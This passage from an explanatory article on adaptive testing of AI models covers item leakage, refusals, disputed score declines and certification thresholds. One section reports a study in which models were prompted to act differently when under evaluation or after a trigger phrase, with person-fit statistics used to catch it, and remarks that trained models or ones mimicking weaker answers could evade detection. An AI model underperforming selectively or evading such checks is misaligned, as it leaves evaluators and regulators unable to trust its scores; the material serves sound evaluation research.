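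When a person has seen a question, only that person gains an advantage, but once a developer has trained a model on an item, every copy of the model has the advantage, and later models trained on the same data are likely to have it too. The number of developers that have received an item therefore matters more than the number of tests. At an exposure rate of 12%, twenty tests of one developer's models can reveal 92% of an item bank to that developer and none of it to competitors.

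If a test item and its answer are online, a system with web access can look them up during the test, even if it was never trained on them. A cut-off date for the training data doesn't prevent this, and an item that was secret at the start of the week may be public by the end. Evaluators can record what the system searches for or switch off web access, but switching it off changes the test if the aim is to measure how well the system researches online.

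AI systems are easier to test than people in one respect, because a model's weights don't change when it answers a question. If evaluators run the model on their own computers, with no outside connection and no memory carried between sessions, it can take the same items repeatedly without learning them. Evaluators can therefore repeat a test under different conditions, or try out new items on models with publicly available weights, without making the items unfit for later use.

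Developers often offer their strongest models only through their own services, so evaluators have to send test items to those developers. They most need to send the hardest items, which are also the scarcest and the most expensive to write.

A cautious evaluator could record which items went to which developer and never send a developer the same item twice, but this would use up the item bank quickly. On WinoGrande, where ATLAS tests average 70 items from a bank of 1,046, a developer could have 14 such tests before items had to repeat, and the last few would use items the software had passed over earlier. A developer that wants to track dozens of versions during training needs either a much larger bank or a separate set of items that nobody uses for certification.

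### Evidence that models have seen benchmark items

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, where the original fixes are also public. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

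Those flaws increase the advantage of prior exposure, because a system that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. The flaws affect at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect better recall of the original fixes rather than better programming.

An adaptive test would make this worse. Around six in ten of the audited problems are faulty, and problems that most models fail get high difficulty values, so the software would give them mainly to the strongest systems. Selecting for high discrimination often weeds out faulty items, but it might not here if newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the fixes. A flawed problem could then separate strong models from weak ones very well.

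The audit shows that models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. To measure that, evaluators need to compare scores on public items with scores on newly written items of the same kind. The two sets must be equally hard, which evaluators can check by giving both to older models that can't have seen either. If the older models do equally well on both sets and a new model does better on the public one, prior exposure is the likely reason.

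Detecting memorization by comparing scores on public and fresh items requires many items, especially when the items are easy. Suppose a model can solve 75% of the problems in a benchmark and has also memorized the answers to a random 20%. It would have solved most of those anyway, so its score rises only to 80%. Detecting that gap with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,100 public items and as many fresh ones. On items that the model can solve half the time, memorizing 20% of the answers raises its score from 50% to 60%, and about 390 items of each kind are enough.

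A small gap on an easy benchmark is not very reassuring about an adaptive test, because the adaptive test concentrates on items near the system's level, where a remembered answer makes the most difference. The resulting bias in the ability estimate can exceed the standard error. Items are also unlikely to leak at random. If the leaked items are the ones the software selects most often, an adaptive test will have a higher share of known answers than the whole bank.

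### When an item appears to get easier

Testers can also look for signs of a leak in a single item's pass rate over time. Suppose systems of a certain ability used to pass the item half the time. If 40% of such systems can now reproduce the leaked answer, and the rest still pass half the time, the pass rate rises to 70%. The item then seems to have become 0.85 logits easier, relative to the systems' ability estimates from their other items.

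Von Davier and colleagues recommend tracking both difficulty and response times, and mention CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, as a way to detect changes in difficulty. A simple version keeps a running total for each item. After each answer, the software adds 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the success probability predicted by the item parameters and a small allowance, such as 0.1. It resets any negative total to zero. The total tends to fall back toward zero if the item hasn't changed. For the leaked item above, it rises by an average of 0.1 per answer, so it reaches an alarm level of 5 after about 50 answers.

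Fifty answers to an item are much harder to collect in AI evaluation than in a language examination. At an exposure rate of 12%, collecting them takes more than 400 tests, and at 1% it takes 5,000. Limiting an item's exposure to prevent leaks therefore also makes a leak harder to notice. Evaluators can partly get around this by pooling items that could have leaked in the same way, such as all those sent to one developer before a certain date. If ten systems each answer five items from the group, evaluators have 50 answers.

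An item can become easier because it leaked, but also because developers may have improved the skill it tests. When ETS investigated the GRE scores, The Dartmouth quoted its vice president John Yopp as arguing that "if there's no unfair advantage, the average stays the same". That assumption is reasonable for a country's students over a year or two. But AI systems improve so quickly that their average scores normally rise a lot, so judging items by raw pass rates would make almost all of them look compromised.

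Comparing an item with the rest of the bank controls for general progress, which higher ability estimates already account for, but it can't distinguish a leak from progress in one area. If developers start training on long multiplication, those items become easier relative to the others even if they never leaked. The comparison also can't detect a leak of the entire bank.

Timing and scope can help distinguish leaked items from real progress. A leak usually affects particular items, whatever their subject, and begins at a particular time, for example when someone posts them online. It may affect only the developers that had access. Real progress should extend to every item that requires the same skill, including items written afterwards. If old multiplication items have become 0.85 logits easier and comparable new ones only 0.2, better multiplication explains about 0.2 of the change and exposure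 probably explains the remaining 0.65. If both have become 0.85 logits easier, the systems have improved at multiplication, and the old items need new difficulty values but can stay in use.

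## How to tell lower ability from other causes of a falling score

On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which makes the BridgeBench AI benchmarks, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had become much worse within a week. On a test of hallucination (inventing false information), the model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and its rank from second to tenth. BridgeMind called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed", or deliberately weakened, the model. VentureBeat reports that the claim spread and that Paul Calcraft, an outside AI researcher, rebutted it. The first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, the model scored 87.6% the first time and 85.4% the second.

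### What the BridgeBench scores show

Calcraft's 87.6% and BridgeMind's 83.3% both describe the first run, so they must measure different things. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) quotes both posts, in which BridgeMind gives an "accuracy" and Calcraft a "score". *BridgeBench Shows Top AI Models at 10% Accuracy Despite Strong Reasoning* (Moho Amer, 2026) reports that on BridgeBench's separate reasoning test, accuracy covers only the final answer, while the overall score also gives credit for the supporting evidence. If the hallucination test works the same way, 83.3% is the accuracy (five tasks out of six) and 87.6% the overall score. This is a guess, and tasks probably allow partial credit, since 68.3% of 30 tasks is 20.5. Either way, 83.3% should not be compared with the second run's 85.4%, which would make the model appear to have improved.

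If accuracy on the six shared tasks stayed at 83.3%, the model must have averaged 64.6% on the 24 new ones for an overall score of 68.3%. The new tasks would then be about one logit harder than the old ones, which would explain the whole fall without any change in the model. The drop in rank means little unless BridgeMind also rescored the other models on all 30 tasks.

The small fall on the shared tasks is also weak evidence. The average dropped 2.2 points over six tasks, which a 13-point loss on one task would be enough to produce. Calcraft attributed most of the drop to a single fabrication, and there were no repeat runs. The original 83.3% was also very imprecise. If each task is scored as right or wrong, five successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

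### Repeating the same items

Giving both versions of a model the same items removes differences in item difficulty and much of the chance error. If the new version fails x items that the old one passed, and passes y items that the old one failed, the success rate has fallen by (x − y)/n, where n is the number of items. If ability has not changed, the standard error of that fall is about √(x + y)/n.

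The precision depends on how often an unchanged model gives a different result on the same item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by repeatedly collecting answers from the same online services. On Do-Not-Answer, a safety benchmark marked by a stable classifier, the median service's results differed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording can change whether an answer passes, the figure was 25%.

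| Comparison over 500 items | Standard error of the fall | Fall needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, 2.8% change by chance | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Same items, 25% change by chance | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Different items, half of them passed | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |

Two adaptive tests usually share few items, so to compare two versions of a model on the same items, evaluators have to give the new version the exact items that the old one took. The developer may have trained on those items in the meantime, but that would normally raise the new version's score, so it is unlikely to explain a fall.

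False alarms also become more common when many people are looking for a decline. If a leaderboard retests 30 unchanged models, each at the 5% level, there is a 79% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. A model that seems to have got worse is also the most likely to attract attention.

### Changes in settings

BridgeMind's comparison was poor evidence, but users had real reasons to complain. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong, but later acknowledged a series of engineering mistakes in Claude Code, its programming tool.

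Anthropic had also changed the model's default reasoning settings. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that on 9 February Opus 4.6 began to adjust how much it reasoned, and that on 3 March its default effort became "medium". On 7 April the default in Claude Code rose to "high" for several groups, including people who pay through the API. Two benchmark runs a week apart could therefore have used different effort levels even if the evaluator changed nothing, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

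Logs can provide evidence of effort that scores don't. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and argued that the model had begun to edit code with much less preparation. According to Okoth, one of her measures was the number of files the model read per edit, which fell from 6.6 to 2.0. She also estimated that the model was reasoning less, but Cherny replied that an interface change had hidden some of the reasoning without reducing it. Hidden reasoning wouldn't explain why the model read fewer files, but a change in the kind of work people gave it might. Evaluators would need to repeat the same tasks to rule that out.

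A model's responses can also get worse because of the software that runs it. According to the software developer Simon Willison, a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software reduced the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025, while the model's name stayed the same. A test during those hours could have measured a real decline in the service, but the score would have been a poor estimate of what the model could do once Anthropic reversed the update.

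### Refusals

A different problem arose in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, software screened every prompt for sensitive topics before the model received it. Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the same fallback.

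Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second-highest result, when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but 55.56%, ranking 94th, when refusals counted as failures. If all the questions were equally difficult, the score would have fallen by 2.4 logits. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the screening affected few of the other tasks.

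If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, comparing them shows roughly how accurate Fable 5 was on the questions it answered, which neither score measures alone. The difference of 37.6 points is the share of the benchmark that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 must have refused at least that share, and at most the 44.4% that it didn't answer correctly, so it got between 89% and 100% of the remaining questions right. Opus 4.8 got at least 85% of the refused questions right, so they weren't unusually hard, and the more capable Fable 5 probably wouldn't have failed most of them.

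How to score a refusal depends on what the score is for:

| Purpose of the score | How to treat a refusal |
|---|---|
| What users receive from the product | As a failure, or as the fallback answer if users would receive one |
| What the model is able to do | As a missing answer, with the refusal rate reported alongside |
| Whether the model refuses the right requests | As the answer itself: right on HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, and wrong on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless ones |

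Stent, who publishes a personal benchmark of language models, leaves refusals out of the quality scores and reports their number separately. This works well when refusals are unrelated to difficulty, but on GPQA they depend on the subject. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every biology question, so a score from the remaining questions is weak evidence of its ability in biology.

A comparison model can help show whether the unanswered tasks were easier or harder than the rest. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without help, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those same tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set, so the tasks Fable 5 completed were apparently no easier than average, at least for GPT-5.5. Leaving out the refused tasks should therefore have caused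 little bias.

Refusals distort the score more in an adaptive test, where marking 40% of the items wrong because the model refused them can put the estimate about 1.6 logits too low. Treating refusals as missing avoids this, but the software then replaces the refused items with others, which may come mostly from permitted subjects. A quota for each subject would expose the gap, because the test would not get enough biology answers to fill that quota. The evaluator also has to search the logs for answers from a fallback model, since Claude Code recorded the change of model separately from the answer.

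### Early slips

A strong system can also fail an easy item by accident, for example when it formats its answer wrongly or a tool crashes. The estimate recovers slowly from an accident at the start of an adaptive test, because the first items are already too easy for a strong system and a wrong answer leads to even easier ones that reveal little about its ability.

Rulison and Loken (2009) found in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, a study of human testing, that early mistakes could leave an able student's final ability estimate considerably too low even after 45 items. Early lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias.

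The three-parameter model allows for lucky guesses but not for slips, so a wrong answer on an easy item counts in full. The final estimate falls by roughly

a × SE²

for each such slip, where a is the item's discrimination and SE the final standard error. If SE is 0.3, one slip lowers the estimate by 0.09 when a = 1 and by 0.18 when a = 2. Two slips at a = 2 cost 0.36, more than the standard error. A test that begins with its most discriminating items is therefore more vulnerable.

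The four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord introduced in 1981, adds a ceiling d just below one:

P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If d = 0.98, even the strongest system fails an item 2% of the time. The next table shows how strongly a wrong answer pulls the estimate down at different distances between the system's ability and the item's difficulty, for an item with a = 1 and no guessing.

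| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Pull with no ceiling | Pull with d = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The four-parameter model caps the probability of a correct answer below 1, so a failure on a very easy item looks more like an accident than evidence of low ability. Rulison and Loken found that using this model with a wider prior reduced the error in the scores of able students who started badly. This combination worked slightly better than starting with less discriminating items.

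Evaluators of AI systems would struggle to estimate a separate ceiling for every item. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried, the four-parameter model sometimes fitted the data worse than the simpler three-parameter one. A worse fit should be impossible, because the simpler model is a special case of the other, so the software must have failed to find the best values. The researchers were estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from roughly 170 AI models. Evaluators could instead set one ceiling for all items. Repeating items rarely works with people, but evaluators can also give an AI system the first few items again in fresh contexts, and an accidental error will usually disappear.

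### Measuring how well the answers fit

Failing easy items while passing hard ones is suspicious even when the final score looks normal. Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely a system's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. The best known is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams described in 1985.

The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers. For each item this is log P if the answer is right and log(1 − P) if it is wrong. Adding these over all items gives a total, l. The software then subtracts the total it would expect at that ability and divides by the standard deviation:

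l_z = (l − expected l) / √variance

A strongly negative l_z means the answers are unusually improbable. Suppose a Rasch test has six items, two each at difficulties −2, 0 and 2. One system passes both easy items and one medium item. Another fails both easy items but passes one medium item and both hard ones. Each gets three right, so each has an ability estimate of 0, but l_z is +0.74 for the first and −5.44 for the second.

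A low l_z indicates an odd response pattern but not its cause, which could be leaked answers, faulty items, deliberate failure on one topic or an ordinary weakness in one subject. Refused biology questions marked as wrong would also lower l_z, so evaluators should deal with refusals first.

### Detecting models that were told to behave differently

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on models answering 196 HarmBench items. They used a system prompt to tell the models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In "uniform" runs, this instruction applied to every item; in "targeted" runs, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest; and in "triggered" runs, only when a particular phrase appeared.

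A run was flagged if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, and 10% of 171 ordinary models also had values that low. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, the 10% threshold would have been −1.28, so evaluators should set the threshold using l_z values from real models instead of a statistical table.

| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| One category (targeted) | 28 of 31 (90%) |
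| After a phrase (triggered) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item (uniform) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Uniform caution mostly looks like a different level of ability, so l_z often misses it. The detection rate for uniform runs was about 20% when the prompt gave a plain instruction or assigned a persona, but 70% when it offered an incentive.

The study calls this behaviour sandbagging, a term for deliberate underperformance, but the scores rose. HarmBench counts a refusal as correct, so uniform caution raised the median ability estimate by 1.69 logits. Under the Rasch model, the person-fit statistic l_z treats unexpected failures and unexpected successes symmetrically, so it might work as well on a model that hides a capability, but the experiment doesn't test that.

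The study also used only prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues think that models trained to vary their behaviour would probably be harder to catch, and they don't claim to detect a model trained to evade these tests. A system that could copy a weaker system's answers would fit the weaker ability perfectly.

A 10% false-alarm rate among honest systems is high. If 5% of all systems underperform selectively and the test catches 90% of them, only about a third of the systems it flags will be real cases. A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate a score than to reject it.

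### Why adaptive tests are bad at detecting misfit

Each item's contribution to l can be written as log(1 − P) + u × log(P/(1 − P)), where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only u varies by chance, and its variance is P(1 − P). The variance in l_z is therefore

Σ P(1 − P) × [log(P/(1 − P))]²

When P = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the item contributes nothing. If every item matches the system's ability perfectly, every possible set of answers has the same probability, so the variance is zero and l_z is undefined. This matching makes an adaptive test most efficient, but it leaves no differences in probability for person fit to measure.

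| Distance between ability and difficulty (logits) | Probability of the likelier answer | Information about ability | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

No real test matches every item perfectly to the system's ability, but a good one comes close. With 45 items that are all a quarter of a logit from that ability, the variance is only 0.7. Spreading them evenly over three logits in each direction raises the variance to 12.4, but also raises the standard error from 0.30 to 0.38.

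The detection rates for HarmBench come from fixed sets of items that cover a wide range of difficulty. Cutting the set from 196 items to 100 changed the rates little. An adaptive test might have much lower detection rates even with 100 items, because few of them would be clearly too easy or too hard.

### Adding easy and hard check items

Evaluators can avoid this problem by adding some items that the system should almost certainly pass and others that it should almost certainly fail. The variance is greatest for items about 2.4 logits below or above the estimated ability, where an ordinary system passes 92% of the easy items and 8% of the hard ones.

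Suppose a system skips 30% of all items at random, which makes its ability estimate 0.92 logits too low. Its answers on matched items look normal, but it passes only 68% of the easy check items. With ten check items and an alarm after three failures, evaluators would catch this system 68% of the time. An ordinary system would set off the alarm 4% of the time, or about 9% if its estimate were 0.3 logits too high. With 20 check items and an alarm after five failures, evaluators would catch the skipping system 83% of the time, and an ordinary system with a correct estimate would set off the alarm 2% of the time.

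Hard check items detect prior exposure in the same way. A system that already knows 30% of the answers passes 32% of the hard items instead of 8%, so ten hard items detect it equally often. But easy items can't detect a system that lowers its performance in proportion to difficulty, as if its ability were lower on every item.

Check items lengthen the test moderately. Ten of them provide as much information about ability as three matched items, so a 45-item test would need about 52 items to keep a standard error of 0.3. With ten easy and ten hard check items, it would need about 59. Experts should verify the answer keys of the check items before the test, because a single mislabelled easy item adds one failure for every capable system. The evaluator should also scatter the check items through the test and make them look like the rest, or a system might recognise them and answer them differently.

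### Comparing a system with its own past

Comparing a system with its own earlier results can reveal changes that person fit misses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated a model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with its previous estimate. They flagged any change larger than the smallest difference that 40 items could reliably detect between ordinary models. This caught 84% of the uniform runs. Together with l_z, it caught 94% to 97% of each of the three types of run, but using two tests also gives an honest system two chances to be wrongly flagged.

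A score that falls after an update may reflect a real change in ability. An old estimate is also a poor baseline if the system was already underperforming when evaluators obtained it.

Two models can have the same ability but succeed on different items. A response fingerprint compares a model's results item by item with stored results, so it can detect a change even if the score stays the same. For 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, the 40-item ability test couldn't tell the two models apart on any benchmark, but their results still differed on a median of 1,052 items across the full collection.

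Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then collected new answers from 16 online services, using 500 items for each. Two of the services appeared to run the same model under different names, and the method correctly did not distinguish between them. It identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. In another case, a service's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with a normal variation of 2.0%. The service had changed while the model name stayed the same, but the comparison doesn't show whether the provider had replaced the model or altered how it ran.

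Fingerprints are well suited to checking accusations like BridgeMind's, because they directly test whether the service still behaves as before. They work only if someone stored individual answers, and usually several repeats, before the dispute began.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with cheap checks and with those that could invalidate the later ones:

1. **Same items.** Give the new version the items that the old one took. If the fall disappears, the item sets probably differed in difficulty, as in the BridgeBench case.
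2. **Same settings.** Fix the model version, effort level, prompt, tools, output limit and provider. If the old settings are no longer available, the comparison covers the whole service and can't isolate the model.
3. **Refusals.** Count refusals, empty replies and answers from fallback models. Calculate the score with refusals as failures and again with them as missing. A large gap means that the result depends on the scoring rule.
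4. **Sampling error.** Repeat both runs several times. Compare the fall with the variation between repeats, and allow for the number of models tested.
5. **Fit.** Calculate l_z and inspect the easy and hard check items, then look at the results by subject. If failures are concentrated in one subject, report it separately instead of letting it lower a general ability estimate.
6. **Past ability.** Compare the estimate with several earlier ones and the answers with stored fingerprints. If the developer says that the model hasn't changed, a large difference calls for an explanation from the developer before anyone attributes it to ability.
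7. **Fresh items.** Give both versions new items of known difficulty that neither has seen. If the old version loses its lead, it probably owed that lead to known answers. If it stays ahead, retest the new version with different prompts and stronger incentives. This check comes last because each use exposes items that are expensive to replace.

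## What an adaptive score can certify

To certify a system, testers use its ability estimate to make a yes-or-no decision. They set a cut score on the ability scale and need to know only whether the system is above or below it. The test can therefore be shorter the farther the system is from the cut score.

### When to stop

Adaptive pass-fail tests usually follow one of two stopping rules. Under the simpler rule, the software calculates a confidence interval around the ability estimate after each answer and stops the test once the whole interval lies on one side of the cut score.

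The NCLEX, the licensing examination for nurses in the United States and Canada, is an adaptive test that uses the Rasch model. Since 2023, each candidate has answered between 85 and 150 questions, 15 of which are unscored. After 85 questions, the test stops as soon as there is 95% confidence that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. If the test reaches 150 questions without that confidence, the computer compares the final ability estimate with the standard and ignores the uncertainty.

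With well-matched items, 70 counted questions give a standard error of 0.24 logits. A one-sided 95% bound can then decide whether someone passes if their estimate is at least 0.39 logits from the standard. Checking after every answer raises the risk of a wrong result, because each check is another chance for a lucky or unlucky run to end the test. A minimum test length limits this risk.

The other rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and Mark Reckase later applied to adaptive testing. It compares two specific abilities, one on each side of the cut score. For a cut score of 1.0, testers might choose 0.5 and 1.5. After each answer the software updates

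ratio = P(answers so far | θ = 1.5) / P(answers so far | θ = 0.5)

If testers accept a 5% error rate at each of the two points, the system passes when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and fails when it drops to 1/19. A right answer on a Rasch item with difficulty 1.0 multiplies the ratio by 1.65, and a wrong one divides it by 1.65. The test therefore ends when right answers outnumber wrong ones by six, or wrong ones outnumber right ones by six. The test takes an average of 13 items for a system one logit from the cut score, 22 for a system at 0.5 or 1.5, and 36 for a system exactly at the cut score.

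The 5% error limit doesn't apply to systems between the two points. A system with ability 1.2 is above the cut score but still fails 23% of the time. If testers declare a system harmless when it fails, they should put the upper point at the cut score, which keeps the error rate near 5% or lower for every system above it.

The rules also work best with different items. A confidence interval narrows fastest when item difficulty is near the system's ability, while the ratio test works best when it is near the cut score. A bank built for the ratio test therefore needs no items at the level of the strongest systems, unless the cut score is that high. But the ratio test gives every system much the same items, so they leak sooner.

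### Certifying competence or its absence

A company that buys a coding system may want a certificate that the system is competent. A regulator may want a clearance, which certifies that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Both can use the same scale, but the same fault in the test has opposite consequences for the two certificates.

Prior exposure usually raises the estimate, which leads to false certificates of competence or, in a test for a dangerous capability, to false alarms. False alarms have drawbacks but err on the side of caution. Low effort, refusals and a weak test setup lower the estimate, which can cause a competent system to miss a certificate it deserves or a dangerous one to be judged safe.

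Exposure can also cause a false clearance. If the calibration models were exposed to the answers and the new system wasn't, the new system's estimate will be too low.

Incentives also differ, because a developer that wants a certificate of competence will look for the prompts and tools that raise the score, while one that wants a clearance has little reason to.

### A worked clearance

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a cut score of 1.0, and a system's estimate is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. The estimate is below the cut score, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is

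0.6 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 1.09

so the evaluator can't clear the system. For the bound to fall to 1.0, the standard error must be (1.0 − 0.6)/1.645, or about 0.24. That takes 68 well-matched Rasch items instead of 45.

Even 68 items may not be enough, because the estimate will change as the test continues. If the system's true ability is 0.6, its estimate after 68 items is as likely to be above 0.6 as below, so the system has only a 50% chance of being cleared. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 155 items.

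With a standard error of 0.3, any estimate between 0.51 and 1.49 is inconclusive, supporting neither clearing the system nor certifying that it has the capability. The NCLEX rule for tests that reach their maximum length would still place this system below the cut score. If all abilities were equally plausible beforehand, there would be a 9% chance that its true ability was above 1.0. A licensing board has to pass or fail each candidate, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities can refuse to certify when a test is inconclusive.

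Repeated testing weakens the 5% limit. If a developer submits ten versions of a system, each exactly at the cut score with a 5% chance of clearance, the chance that at least one is cleared is about 40%. A certificate should therefore list every attempt.

### Bias and test length

More items reduce chance error but not bias. Suppose a system is cleared if the upper bound of its ability estimate falls below 1.0. A system with a true ability of 1.2 should not be cleared. But if it refuses 20% of the items at random and the software marks them wrong, its estimate settles at about 0.69. The table gives the chance that this system is cleared on a test of matched items.

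| Items | Standard error | False clearance with full effort | False clearance with 20% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.30 | 1% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.4% | 46% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.1% | 71% |
| 400 | 0.10 | under 0.1% | 93% |

A longer test makes a false clearance less likely when the system gives full effort, but more likely when it refuses items, because the interval then narrows around the wrong value. A longer test would also make a false clearance more likely if item difficulty shifted between the calibration models and the new system.

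An evaluator can allow for bias by raising the upper bound by the largest downward error that the checks can't rule out. In the worked example, the estimate is 0.4 below the cut score. If up to 10% of items could have gone unattempted unnoticed, the allowance is 0.22, and clearance takes about 350 items instead of 68. If the share could be 20%, the allowance is 0.51, which is more than the 0.4 gap, so no number of items is enough.

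The test setup can have effects at least this large. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made a program run 190 times faster with a standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark.

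The prompt can also affect a score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In July 2026, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reported that scores on three mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a custom prompt from the developer. CAISI also switched off the filters around several American models to reduce refusals when it measured capability, then switched them on to test safeguards. It did not remove the refusals trained into the models themselves, so these could still have lowered the capability scores.

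### From the item bank to the real task

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity concerns the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Michael Kane later proposed that testers write out the whole argument from answers to decision and look for its weakest step. For a clearance on cyberattacks, the argument has four steps:

1. The answers are right or wrong as marked.
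2. The score on the selected items matches the score the system would get on the whole bank.
3. Performance on the bank predicts what the system could do in a real attack.
4. A system below the cut score is safe enough for the proposed use.

A small standard error helps only with step 2. Evidence that a short test recovers a full-bank score also helps only with that step, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly judged their adaptive safety tests by such evidence. If the bank leaves out a skill that attackers need, a short test that reproduces the full-bank score perfectly also leaves it out.

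Even before step 3, anyone who uses a single score to summarize ability should also show that the test's internal structure supports one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recounts this requirement from the testing Standards. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) examined validity more broadly. Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found common weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers.

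CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tasks matters. On the developer's reported benchmarks, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, using a suite that CAISI had fixed in advance and that included non-public tests. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 199 points (about 1.1 logits) behind Opus 4.6, while the 95% margin on DeepSeek's score was only 28 points (0.16 logits).

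Exposure could explain part of this gap, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 on the non-public tests. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse on hacking challenges from a public platform, so it may have been weaker at the skills its developer's benchmarks covered less.

An adaptive certificate needs a rule for content as well as precision. The NCLEX fixes the share of questions from each area of nursing. CAISI weights its five domains equally, which is also a choice and affects the overall score. CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber capability. GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on that scale, but its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an older model, so a decision about cyberattacks should use the cyber scale.

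Evidence for step 3 has to come from outside the bank. In July 2026, the British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). This benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known software flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

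Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 would not have justified a clearance. The institutes also gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation was easier than many real attacks because it had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route through the network. Even so, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

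### Where to put the cut score

Kimi K3's result raises another problem. An ability estimate marks the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time. That is a sensible or even lenient standard for competence, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. A system with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

Under the Rasch model, a system passes an item 10% of the time when its ability is 2.2 logits below the item's difficulty. If a 10% success rate on an attack with difficulty 3.2 is already dangerous, the cut score should be 1.0. A cut score of 3.2 would clear systems that succeed almost half the time.

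For the NCLEX, a panel of nurses judges how a barely competent nurse would do on each question. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have no examples of models with those capabilities to base such a judgment on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes CoBench, a test in which a model tries to find the causes of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it couldn't replace them. Nobody can check the 85% figure directly until such a model exists.

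CoBench is a rule-out test. A system that fails something the capability requires presumably lacks the capability, but a system that passes may lack something else it requires. Such a test can't rule out the capability in systems that pass it. Anthropic stopped using its older research tasks for this purpose because Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them. It may also be hard to tell inability from low effort. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations.

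### Official use as of October 2026

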